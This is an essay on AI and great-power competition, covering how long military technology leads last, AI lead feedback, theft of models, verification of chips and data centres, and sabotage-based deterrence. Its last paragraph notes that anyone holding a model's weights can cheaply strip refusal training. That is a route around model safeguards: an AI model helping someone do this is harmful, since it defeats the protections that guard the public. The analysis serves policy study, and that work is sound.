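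### Peace inside orders and conflict between them

Reiter was reviewing *Only the Dead* (2019), in which the political scientist Bear Braumoeller tested the claim that war is in decline. Braumoeller told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he had looked for a decline in three senses and found it in only one, and only at the end of the Cold War. *Trends in International Warfare*, a summary from his research group, concludes that extremely lethal wars are no less likely now than in the 1930s.

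Reiter accepted that war had not become less frequent during the Cold War but was more hopeful about the period after it. He counted seventeen years without a war between states, from 2003 to 2020, leaving aside the fighting in eastern Ukraine. That was the longest such period since before Napoleon, but Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Braumoeller thought that international orders explained much more about war than the passage of time did. An order is a group of states, such as the Concert of Europe, the Soviet bloc or the American-led group of democracies, that accept common rules, usually under one or more leading states. Members of the same order seldom fight one another, but conflict between members of different orders is common. According to a Law & Liberty review of his book, Braumoeller found the most peace where a single order prevailed, as under the Concert and after the Cold War.

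A later study that lists Braumoeller as a co-author gives a reason to doubt that this supports having one leader or one set of rules. *Hierarchy and war* (van Beek, Lopate and colleagues, 2023) uses a computer simulation of 200 states, three of which can lead orders. States bargain over disputes and sometimes fight. Each can join an order if the protection is worth what its leader demands in return. Membership gives a state better information about its opponents and means that an attacker would lose more by fighting it.

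In the simulation, improving either benefit reduced wars both between and within orders. Wars between orders became more common when states cared more about how countries should be governed. States that disagreed on this were the most likely to fight, and they also joined different orders. Being in different orders did not make them more hostile to each other. When the general danger of war rose, more states sought protection, so more orders formed.

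van Beek and colleagues think history fits this account, because international tension rose before rival orders formed in the interwar period and the Cold War. A simulation can't prove that the same thing happened among real states. It does show that the correlation Braumoeller found could exist even if rival orders do nothing to cause war. If so, persuading China not to build an order of its own would not remove the quarrel that made it want one.

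### Allison's sixteen rivalries

The best-known count in the debate about China comes from *Destined for War* (2017) by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. He identified sixteen cases over the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and judged that twelve ended in war. The exceptions were Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the Cold War superpowers, and Germany's rise within Europe since 1990.

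Twelve of Allison's sixteen cases ended in war, but that 75 per cent share is a poor estimate of the risk of war between the United States and China. Historians write most about rivalries that turned violent, so peaceful rises are easier to overlook. If Allison missed eight peaceful rises, the true share would be 50 per cent. His cases also overlap. Three of the twelve wars belong to the two world wars, because he counts Germany's challenge in Europe and Japan's in the Pacific separately for the second.

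Some of Allison's coding is doubtful too. When Japan attacked the United States in 1941, the American economy was several times larger than Japan's, so Japan was not about to displace the United States. Japanese leaders did fear that their position would worsen, but that is a motive for preventive war by the weaker side. Even sixteen independent and perfectly coded cases would be compatible with an underlying rate of war anywhere from about 48 to 93 per cent.

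All twelve wars began before any country had nuclear weapons. Both of the post-1945 rivalries on his list stayed peaceful. Two cases are too few to prove much, but they are the only ones he lists in which the ruling power had a nuclear arsenal, as the United States does now.

### The configurations side by side

Correlations from the Cold War alone can't separate the effects of bipolarity from those of nuclear weapons, because both arrived in the same decade. Geography may matter too. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, neighbouring states have been much more likely to fight than states without a common border, and the superpowers' homelands were mostly far apart. The United States and Russia had also not fought each other before 1945, apart from clashes during Russia's civil war.

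The table shows, for each historical configuration, how far the major powers stayed at peace and how far the strongest power was restrained. The periods overlap, so the rows are not independent cases.

| Configuration | War among its major powers | Wars on weaker states | Restraint of the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| British naval supremacy, 1815–1914 | Britain fought Russia, 1854–56 | China twice, many colonial wars | Some towards strong states, little towards China |
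| Concert of Europe, 1815–54 | None | Interventions in Naples and Spain | Strong among members |
| Six European powers, 1871–1914 | None until the general war of 1914 | Colonial conquests | By rivals, until July 1914 |
| Naval limits, 1922–36 | None | Japan in Manchuria, Italy in Ethiopia | Mainly on battleships |
| American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49 | None | None by the United States | By weakness, cost and moral objections |
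| Nuclear bipolarity, 1949–89 | Korea, depending on the coding | Vietnam, Hungary, Afghanistan and others | Strong between the superpowers, weak in their own spheres |
| American primacy after 1991 | None | Iraq twice, Yugoslavia, Afghanistan | Weak, mostly through costs felt later |

Major powers avoided war with each other for decades under several configurations. In every row except the four-year American monopoly, at least one leading state attacked weaker ones. Changing the number of major powers has therefore protected weak states much less than it has protected the major powers themselves.

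### Does history tend towards larger units?

Some people who expect a single power to control advanced AI see that outcome as the end of a long trend of political consolidation. The Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states in 1648, and about seven occupy the same territory today. Almost all of those seven belong to the European Union, NATO or both.

The trend depends heavily on where and when one starts counting. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, mostly because European empires broke up. The Soviet Union became fifteen countries in 1991. Rome once governed the whole Mediterranean coast, which more than twenty states now share. China has reunited after several long divisions, but western Europe has not reunited since the Roman Empire fell.

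States can also consolidate into larger units without all becoming one. A world of three equal superstates would be more consolidated than today's and still multipolar. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1950 that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a collapse into barbarism or a world government with a monopoly of major weapons. None of these had happened by 2000, although the United States was then far more powerful than any other country.

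The causes of past growth in political units are more informative than the trend. Napoleon and Prussia merged German states largely by force, while the members of the European Union joined by consent. Empires often broke up when it became too expensive to hold territory whose people wanted to govern themselves. If AI made surveillance and policing much cheaper, a conqueror might be able to keep territory that earlier empires would have lost.

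## How long military leads last, and whether an AI lead would

A state that alone held a very powerful technology could use it to gain lasting control only if it acted before a rival matched or countered that technology. The United States had about four years to do this with the atomic bomb but did not. Other leads have lasted from a few months to several decades, though their length often depends on how they are measured. A lead of a few months could matter more in AI than it did in the past if AI speeds up the research that extends the lead. Copying, theft and a shortage of chips would make the lead harder to extend.

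### Six leads, measured twice

A lead lasts from when the first holder acquires a technology until the second does, but "acquires" can mean testing it, finishing a weapon or having a force ready to fight. The table gives two lengths for each lead, based on two reasonable definitions of acquisition.

| Technology | First and second holder | Event counted | Lead | Another event | Lead by that event |
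|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, Germany | Ship enters service, 1906 and 1909 | 34 months | Construction begins, 1905 and 1906 | 14 months, over the United States |
| Fission bomb | United States, Soviet Union | First test, 1945 and 1949 | 49 months | First drop from an aircraft, 1945 and 1951 | 74 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, Soviet Union | First test described as a hydrogen bomb, 1952 and 1953 | 9 months | First test of a two-stage design, 1952 and 1955 | 37 months |
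| Satellite | Soviet Union, United States | First orbit, 1957 and 1958 | 4 months | First successful photographic spy satellite, 1960 and 1962 | 20 months, for the United States |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States, Soviet Union | First flight test, 1968 and 1973 | 5 years | Deployment, 1970 and 1975 | 5 years |
| Stealth combat aircraft | United States, China | Enters service, 1983 and 2017 | 34 years | First flight, 1981 and 2010 | 28½ years, over Russia |

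The American lead in hydrogen bombs is the hardest to measure, because it depends on which tests are compared. The American device of November 1952 was the size of a small building, and no aircraft could carry it. The Soviet device of August 1953 fitted in a bomber but got most of its energy from fission. In November 1955 the Soviet Union dropped a two-stage bomb, the design that allows much larger explosions, from an aircraft. The United States did not do so until May 1956, though it had bombs ready for emergency use in 1954. The Americans led by nine months if the 1953 Soviet device counts as a hydrogen bomb and by three years if only two-stage devices count, but they trailed by six months in dropping a two-stage bomb from an aircraft.

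The choice of milestone can also change who came first. The Soviet Union reached orbit first, but the United States was first to photograph its rival from space, which mattered more to American generals. Japan began building a battleship designed for twelve 12-inch guns in May 1905, five months before Britain began *Dreadnought*, but ran short of the guns and finished the ship with a mixture of sizes.

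Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a similar table of the years in which various countries acquired fission and fusion bombs, satellite launchers, long-range missiles and multiple warheads. Because it gives only years, the four months between the first Soviet and American satellites look like a year. Bostrom wanted to compare such gaps with the time AI might take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition is shorter than the gap between the two leading projects, the leader could complete it before the follower starts.

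The average of the six leads isn't useful for this comparison. Measured to the first event in the table, the median lead is about three and a half years and the mean is almost eight, because stealth aircraft account for most of the total.

### Races nobody remembers

People who compile such tables pick technologies that two countries competed to build. This biases the tables toward short gaps, because a race requires a rival that wants the same technology and can nearly build it. The United States put a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier into service in 1961, and France became the second country to do so in 2001, but few people describe this forty-year gap as a race. The Soviet Union had nuclear submarines from the late 1950s and could probably have built such a carrier much earlier than France did, but it spent its money on other things.

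The average length of past leads excludes technologies that no one else ever acquired, because there is no interval to measure. It can also miss technologies that were copied within weeks, because such short leads are easily forgotten. The first omission lowers the average and the second raises it, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

*Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) introduces a Correlates of War data set that records when countries adopted 29 weapons between 1816 and 2023. The weapons fall into seven groups: small arms (including flintlock muskets), machine guns, artillery, tanks, fighter aircraft, combat helicopters and armed drones. The data come from about 500 sources, including arms makers' sales registers and declassified intelligence reports.

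The list leaves out most of the technologies in the table above. It covers only conventional weapons, so it excludes nuclear bombs. It omits warships because landlocked countries have no use for them, and ballistic missiles because Hariri and Wingender originally wanted to study how governments repress their own people. They included an improved version of an existing weapon only if many countries later used it, so an improvement that one country kept to itself would not appear.

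Most of these weapons spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last few countries adopted them. Prussia pioneered the breech-loading rifle, which fired three to five times as fast as older rifles and let soldiers reload lying down. Only a few of its allies copied it before Prussia beat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. By 1870 almost every army had breech-loading rifles.

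Countries at the technological frontier took five to ten years on average to adopt a weapon after its first appearance anywhere. This is longer than the typical lead of a first holder, because the second country to adopt a weapon is by definition quicker than the third or fourth. Suppose that each capable rival needs eight years on average, and that each has the same chance of success every month, independently of the others. A leader with one such rival keeps its lead for eight years on average. With four, somebody catches up after

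8 ÷ 4 = 2 years

A technological monopoly should therefore be harder to keep in a multipolar system than in a bipolar one, if the rivals are equally able. In practice one rival may be much better than the rest, or all of them may be stuck on the same problem.

Countries also adopt weapons sooner when they face danger. Hariri and Wingender compared each country's record across weapons and found that countries adopted a weapon about two and a half years sooner if they went to war within a decade of its invention, and about three years sooner if a neighbour adopted it in that decade.

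In 103 wars between states, the attacker won 89 per cent of the time when it had the more advanced weapons and 50 per cent when it had the less advanced ones, counting draws as half a win. Allowing for the attacker's greater material resources reduced the gap from 39 percentage points to 29. Even the smaller gap is only a correlation, since governments start wars they expect to win.

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, find a related pattern in civilian technology. They tracked the use of twenty inventions, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over two centuries. On average, use per person grew by about 4.3 per cent a year, but it grew by about 5.6 per cent when world power was one standard deviation less concentrated than average. At the faster rate, use doubles in about twelve years instead of sixteen.

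One theory is that governments usually protect industries that a new technology would ruin, but stop doing so when they fear other states. Sweden's parliament had rejected state money for railways for more than 25 years when the Crimean War broke out in 1853. It soon approved the money, and a leading supporter compared railways to fortifications. The world has had only a few large swings in the distribution of power since 1820, so other causes may explain part of this pattern. Still, the pattern suggests that a leading country that frightens others may speed up their efforts to catch up.

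### Why stealth lasted and radar did not

*The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), a thesis for the US Air Force, compares three leads in detail. Brow credits Britain with a lead of about nine months in early-warning radar, and the United States with leads of four years in atomic weapons and nearly twenty years in stealth.

German radar sets were smaller, more accurate and easier to move than British ones, and the basic discoveries were German. But Britain had one urgent purpose, to stop bombers. Air Marshal Hugh Dowding's command linked the radar stations to control rooms that sent fighters up only when an attack was coming. All the radar equipment Britain had installed by the end of 1940 cost about as much as one battleship. The Luftwaffe's intelligence chief did not mention the radar network in his July 1940 survey of British air defences. Brow's figure of nine months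 is loose, since the main air battle lasted from July to October, but he makes a good case that Britain led in organisation and not in equipment.

Stealth lasted longer partly because the problem looked hopeless. The distance at which a radar detects an aircraft varies with the fourth root of its radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar waves:

range ∝ (cross-section)^(1/4)

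Halving an aircraft's radar cross-section reduces the range at which radar can detect it by only about 16 per cent. To reduce the range by 90 per cent, designers had to make the cross-section 10,000 times smaller, and most of them thought this wasn't worth trying. The American company Lockheed achieved very large reductions in the 1970s, and the government kept the programme secret so that nobody else would learn the problem could be solved. In the 1991 war against Iraq, stealth aircraft made up 2.5 per cent of the force and struck 31 per cent of the first day's targets.

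The lead also lasted because the rival it was aimed at collapsed. Brow dates its end to 2002, when China and Russia were developing layered defences to keep American forces at a distance. The date is approximate because he bases it largely on when an American research institute first published papers about such defences. China did not have its own stealth fighter in service until 2017, which suggests that a lead can end when a rival finds a way to counter the technology, long before anyone copies it.

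Brow concludes that military leads are short in a bipolar world and last longer in a unipolar one. He has only one case of each, and the two cases, bombs and stealth aircraft, differ in many other ways. The Soviet Union might have answered stealth within ten years if it had survived, but there is no way to test this.

### Paying for a weapon and knowing how to make it

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that how quickly states copy a new weapon depends on whether they can afford it and whether their armed forces are willing to reorganise around it. A weapon is easier to afford when civilian demand helps to pay for the underlying technology. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require little reorganisation, so rich states can adopt them quickly if they want to. Carrier warfare is expensive and also requires a navy to rebuild its training, tactics and careers around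 aircraft, so few states have mastered it.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in a 2019 article that money and willingness are no longer enough to copy a rival's advanced weapons. Modern weapons have so many interacting parts that a country can steal the plans and still fail to build them. Much of the necessary knowledge is held by experienced engineering teams and cannot be fully written down. They contrast how quickly Germany matched *Dreadnought* with China's long struggle to match the American F-22 fighter. China spied extensively and had far more foreign technology to learn from than Germany did, but its J-20 entered service about twelve years after the F-22, at first without the engines intended for it.

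Horowitz's theory better predicts which states will adopt a weapon, and Gilli and Gilli's better predicts how good their copies will be. China did eventually build its fighter, so complexity only delayed it.

AI fits each account only partly. The factories that make the most advanced chips are as hard to copy as jet engines, for the reasons Gilli and Gilli give. But a trained model is a computer file, and a stolen copy works as well as the original. Commercial customers pay for much of the development, which on Horowitz's theory should help the technology spread. An army would still have to reorganise to use AI well, as Britain did with radar and Germany at first did not.

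### What a four-month lag measures

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private, by about four months. Epoch also combines the results of many tests into a single capabilities index, whose highest score has been rising by about 14 points a year. The lag is therefore worth

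14 × 4 ÷ 12 ≈ 4.7

or about five points. If progress doubled in speed and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would be about nine points.

Neither Epoch's figure for the lag nor the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 range for Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks measures a general gap between China and the United States. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, but they can keep their best ones private, and American companies can publish strong models too. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, so a comparison of released models can miss the real leader.

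As with the hydrogen bomb, the length of an AI lead depends on which event one counts. It could be the day a company finishes training a model, starts using it for its own research, or sells access to it, or the day an army relies on it. The length also depends on which rival one chooses. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. An American company could be a month ahead of another American company while the country as a whole was much further ahead of China.

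### How months could become decades

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, which he put at 20 to 30 years of military technology. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual speed, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of ordinary progress.

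By the same calculation, a four-month lead at ten times the usual speed equals about three years and four months of ordinary progress, which is less than the atomic lead. It would equal 20 years only if progress were 60 times as fast as usual. Aschenbrenner thinks months could be enough if AI improved that abruptly, because the leader might then be able to disable a rival's forces by hacking.

Iraq is also a favourable case for the side with better technology. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that the coalition won so easily because its technology let it exploit Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions, and that a more skilful army with the same tanks would have lost fewer of them.

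A deeper problem with multiplying the length of a past lead by the speedup from AI is that this assumes only the leader speeds up, when the follower may too. Suppose AI lets both sides work ten times as fast, and the follower would once have needed two years to catch up. It would now need about two and a half months. In that time the leader would make about two years of ordinary progress, so its advantage would be no larger than before.

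In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) also used historical cases to argue that even fairly gradual AI progress could put one side in a commanding position. He later added a note saying the original argument contained a big mistake.

### Feedback against copying

The case for a growing lead depends on AI doing AI research, so that the leader improves faster than its rivals. A simple model shows what this requires. Let G be the leader's advantage in index points. In a year it changes at a rate of

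d + (b − c)G

The three other quantities are as follows:

- d is what the leader gains each year from advantages that don't depend on its present lead, such as having more chips.
- b is the extra progress per year that each point of lead brings, because better AI speeds up research.
- c is how much the follower recovers per year for each point it is behind, through published research, hiring, theft or training its models on the leader's outputs.

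If copying is stronger than feedback, so that c is larger than b, the lead settles at

G = d ÷ (c − b)

Suppose that d is 10, b is 0.5 and c is 2.5. The lead settles at 10 ÷ (2.5 − 0.5) = 5 points. If AI becomes more useful in research and b rises to 1.5, the lead settles at 10 points. If b rises above 2.5, the lead grows faster and faster. A steady gap of four or five points today could therefore become a runaway lead later, but only if feedback became stronger than copying.

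The size of b is the hardest thing to judge. Even if a company truthfully reports that AI writes most of its code, its research may not be going much faster, because researchers also choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret the results. If AI does half of the work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, a project that took 100 days takes 50 + 5 = 55, and research runs 1.8 times as fast. If AI does nine-tenths of the work at that speed, the project takes 10 + 9 = 19 days, and research runs more than five times as fast. Automating the last few tasks therefore speeds up research far more than automating the first few.

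Chips could become the next limit. Thousands of automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, as well as chips to run on. The pace at which AI improves AI would then depend on how quickly the leader could build data centres and power stations, and AI speeds up construction much less than programming.

### What a thief gets

Soviet spies shortened the American atomic lead, but they couldn't steal the plants needed to make a bomb. According to Brow, Klaus Fuchs told Soviet scientists about plutonium early in 1943. The Soviet Union still needed uranium, a reactor and a separation plant, and it tested its first bomb more than six years later. A country that stole a trained AI model could start using it the same day on chips it already had.

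*Situational Awareness* distinguishes theft of methods from theft of a model. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to develop methods that would bring as much benefit as making a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. He thought the laboratories' security was so poor that China could steal those methods almost at will. Theft of a model that could do AI research would be worse, because the thief could use it to develop its successor. The thief might even overtake the original developer by taking fewer safety precautions.

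But the leader would keep its chips after a theft. In the model above, a theft that cuts the lead to zero does not change d, so the leader starts to pull ahead again at 10 points a year. In May 2025 the United States had five times China's computing performance. At that ratio, it could run five times as many copies of the stolen model as China could. Theft would do lasting damage if the thief could repeat it, or if the stolen model was already good enough to do whatever the leader had hoped to do first.

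The chip advantage could shrink as well. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that China could already make chips of the same manufacturing generation as Nvidia's A100, an American design from 2020, though they cost two to three times as much for the same performance. He expected electricity to become a tighter limit than chips, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. American export controls may slow China's chip-making, but fear of other states can also persuade a government to pay for what it had long refused to fund, as it did with the Swedish railways.

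### From a better model to a stronger army

A state gains little military advantage from a model until its forces can use it. Suppose the leader trains a model four months before its rival but takes 24 months to put it into service, because of testing, procurement rules and retraining. If the rival takes 18 months, it fields the capability two months before the leader. The stealth aircraft that the coalition used in the Gulf War had first flown ten years earlier. Software can reach soldiers faster than aircraft can, but if a model designs a better missile, the state still has to build it.

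This delay could help a leader who is good at deployment. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an online essay, uses a model of two rival blocs to argue that a leader may not need more capable AI models, because faster deployment and better infrastructure could achieve the same result. Two countries could then have equally capable AI models while one grew steadily richer and better armed. The essay's two-bloc model leaves out allies and other countries, which might sell the follower what it lacked or join it against the leader.

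A country could use a military lead to win a war, as the United States did in Iraq, and still lack a decisive strategic advantage. To gain that advantage over a nuclear power, the leading country would have to disable its rival's nuclear weapons before losing the lead, and be confident enough of success to try.

The leading government would also have to decide what to do before its lead ended. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that very rapid progress would force decisions far faster than human institutions were designed to make them. Truman's officials argued for four years about international control, preventive war and how many bombs to build, and had settled little by the time the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. A government with a four-month lead might have less time than the United States took to write and present the Baruch Plan.

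## Whether rivals could see, count and deter each other's AI

Truman learned of the first Soviet bomb within weeks, and the naval powers of 1922 knew how many battleships each had. This kind of information helped governments deter one another or agree on limits. Outsiders can also see the largest AI data centres, and could count most of the chips inside if the owners let them in. It would be much harder for them to tell what a model can do. A country may also never have enough AI to stop worrying about a rival's.

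### Seeing a breakthrough

Other governments learn that a country can build a bomb when it tests one, because the test shakes the ground and, if held in the open air, also spreads radioactive material across borders.

An AI model gives off no such signal when it becomes able to break into a rival's military networks. Developers find out what a model can do by testing it, and they can miss abilities. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised one language model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from about 18 to 79 per cent by adding the words "Let's think step by step" to the questions. They did not retrain the model, so it already had this ability. A foreign government can easily overlook an ability that the model's own developer has missed.

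The buildings are easier to watch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite pictures of two data centres, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, with company statements and permits. The pictures did not always match these records, so official timetables are not sufficient evidence on their own. But satellite pictures show roofs, cooling plants and power lines, not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the monitored country's help, which suggests that it thinks present methods fall short.

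Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic. They think a project to build superintelligence would need data centres so large that no state could reliably keep it secret. They accept that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips. Even if they are right, a rival would know that the project existed but not how close it was to success.

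### Counting chips and copies

Nobody could list every AI chip by name, as the treaty of 1922 could list every battleship, but the chips come from very few factories. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Cheap consumer chips are a poor substitute. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that hundreds of small chips wired together do much less useful work than their combined speed suggests, because of delays between them and limits on memory.

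*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. A more advanced method would have each chip report its own location. Nuclear inspection works in a similar way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors measure it and watch the sites.

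Counting a country's declared chips does not establish what they are doing or whether the country has more elsewhere. Models are even harder to count than chips because anyone who has a model's file can copy it, whereas a navy that secretly wanted a second battleship had to build one.

Better software also weakens any fixed limit on compute, the processing power used to train and run models. The European Union's AI Act already uses such a figure. According to *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, an online proposal for tracking data centres, developers must notify regulators when they train a general-purpose model with more than about 10²⁵ calculations. Suppose that a treaty turned a figure like this into a ceiling, L, and that better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every h years. After t years, a developer who obeyed the ceiling could achieve as much as

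L × 2^(t/h)

would have achieved at the start. If h is one year, the ceiling allows 32 times as much after five years. To hold ability constant, the parties would have to cut the ceiling to about 3 per cent of its original level, and agree on each cut. Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem to anything like the same degree. Weapon designers have learned to use plutonium more efficiently, but a bomb still takes kilograms of it.

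### Telling military from civilian uses

In a 2023 article in the journal *International Organization*, two political scientists asked why governments manage to limit some weapons and not others. They rated 24 technologies on two scales. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. If this is hard, a treaty needs closer inspection. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If they use it everywhere, an inspector checking one thing will learn secrets about many others. Some technologies changed position over time, so the 24 produced 29 cases.

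| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. States agreed on limits fairly easily. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States relied on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Agreements needed narrow terms or close inspection. | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. States agreed on almost nothing. |

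The one exception in the bottom right corner is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no effective means of verification. The two scholars expect AI to belong in the same corner. A military AI system may look just like a civilian one unless an inspector can study its inner workings, and a government would fear that such an inspection would also expose other weapons and commercial products. The scholars suggest that states try to regulate how others use AI instead of what AI they possess, although a state could then respond only after the harm had occurred.

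The pattern is useful but not conclusive. The corner contains only five cases, and one of them is motor vehicles, which few governments probably wanted to limit by treaty. The same scholars also proposed the scales and placed each technology on them.

Katzke and Futerman use the same scales and agree about AI in general, but they put a superintelligence project in the top left corner. They argue it would need unusually large data centres, and that an economy cannot depend on a system nobody has built yet. States could also keep the chips that train such a system apart from those their armed forces use, so that inspectors would learn less about their militaries.

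Companies already build the largest data centres for commercial reasons, which weakens this argument. An inspector could easily find a data centre and still not know whether the next model trained there was an ordinary product or a bid for superintelligence. But governments could change this. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for weapons and space flight. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in silos and launched its spacecraft from large, well-known sites, and the United States no longer demanded inspections. If countries confined their largest training runs to a few registered sites, a large run anywhere else would be suspicious whatever its purpose.

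### How much AI is enough

Extra missiles add little once a country can retaliate after any attack. If 100 of its 1,000 missiles would survive and could destroy its rival's main cities, adding another 1,000 would double the number that survive but give them no more main cities to target. Such a country can also tolerate a somewhat larger rival force, which made the 1972 arms limits easier to accept.

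Zaidi and Dafoe have good reason to doubt that AI's value levels off in the same way, because a better model can help with weapons, industry, spying and the design of the next model. A country with a thousand automated researchers would still gain from having a million.

Nuclear weapons may nevertheless limit what all this is worth against a nuclear power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that a decisive advantage would require reducing the expected harm from retaliation to a level the leader could accept, which is technically very demanding. Suppose that a country has 200 hidden missiles, and that an attacker has the same independent chance, p, of destroying each one. The chance that none survives is

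p²⁰⁰

If p is 0.9, this is practically zero. At 0.99 it is about 13 per cent, and at 0.999 about 82 per cent. On these numbers, better AI would for a long time be almost useless for disarming the rival, and then suddenly become very useful. In practice the change could come sooner, because one new way of finding submarines might expose them all at once.

More capable AI might therefore add little military advantage up to some threshold, and much more beyond it. The weaker side can take little reassurance from this because it doesn't know how close its rival is to the threshold, so it has a reason to keep building.

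### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks and co-authors expect threats of sabotage to deter any major power from a bid for AI dominance, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The main warning sign would be a rival preparing to let AI systems do AI research with little human involvement, since this could turn a small lead into a large one. The threatened state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could openly hack the project's computers or power supply, and finally bomb its data centres.

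Hendrycks and co-authors want states to make the arrangement safer by explaining in advance which steps they would take and when, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them. The online post *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* makes a hopeful case for the arrangement, arguing that if no country can build superintelligence alone without suffering sabotage, AI will have to develop on terms that the others at least tacitly accept. That would leave more time for safety work and keep one country or company from dominating.

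MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in when the threatened state acts. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage has to come before the harm, when the evidence is only a forecast. Suppose that one suspicious project in twenty is really close to a decisive breakthrough. Suppose also that a government's warning system catches 80 per cent of these dangerous projects and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. When it raises an alarm, the chance that the danger is real is

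(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30 per cent

About seven alarms in ten are false. If the government values the loss from a rival's success at 100 and the loss from sabotage at 20, it should still act whenever the chance that an alarm is real is above 20 per cent. That chance is about 30 per cent, so the government would mostly sabotage harmless projects, whose owners would have good reason to retaliate.

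Another objection is that sabotage may not work for long, because a developer can keep copies of its models in several places, bury its data centres or spread them out. Supporters can reply that a rival only needs to delay a project repeatedly, and that data centres are fragile. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March, cutting power and setting off sprinklers that caused water damage. This is good evidence that a fairly weak state can hit such buildings. It is weaker evidence on whether China would bomb a data centre in Texas, since the United States could answer with nuclear weapons.

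Katzke and Futerman think a state might take that risk. It could hope that a limited strike would not escalate, especially if it used hacking or conventional weapons, and might prefer the danger of escalation to permanent defeat. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and co-authors among the scholars who consider preventive conflict most likely, and cite others who think it very unlikely. MAIM depends on leaders believing that a rival would attack, so it is weakest if such attacks are very unlikely.

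The openness that MAIM requires would make false alarms less likely, but it would also reveal targets to rivals, as the inspections in the Baruch Plan would have.

### Chips that both sides could trust

Building verification into the chips is one way to make AI easier to check. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a small tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip. It could prove what the chip had done, or block uses that a treaty banned. Two blocs that did not trust each other could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock if the two gave different results. They would still need a casing that both trusted, perhaps with one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

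Inspectors would also take random chips from the factory and examine them in detail. If they sample a share p, the chance that they find at least one of n sabotaged chips is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Inspectors who sampled one chip in a thousand would have a 99 per cent chance of catching a batch of 5,000 sabotaged chips, a 63 per cent chance with 1,000, and only a 1 per cent chance with ten. The method is therefore good at stopping a country from secretly training a large model, which takes many chips, but poor at preventing theft, since one compromised device may be enough to extract a finished model, as Aarne and Petrie note. It also doesn't cover ordinary chips that a country has already stockpiled, so inspectors would have to register those separately.

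All of this assumes that a state's best engineers could not defeat the protection undetected, even with the chips in their own buildings. Nobody has tested that at the necessary scale. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on a single rack of chips, and a test site where a government-funded team tries to break the protections. Amodo is building the pilot, so it has an interest in the field's success, but the test site is meant to publish its failures.

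### Showing restraint in advance

Patell and Guest instead ask whether a leader could convince its rivals that it would not destroy them even if it could. Most familiar signals would not do this. If the United States spent heavily to look peaceful, this would not reassure its rivals, because an aggressive American government would be just as willing to spend the money. It would gain even more from avoiding an attack before it was ready. Public promises are also weak, since a state that dominated the world would have little to fear from a bad reputation. Even a sincere government could change its mind or lose an election.

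They find more promise in measures that would make aggression costly or difficult. The United States could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promises. It could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American models should behave. But developers cannot yet reliably make models refuse requests, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its training to refuse. Even a model that refused to plan an attack might help invent a technology that made one possible.

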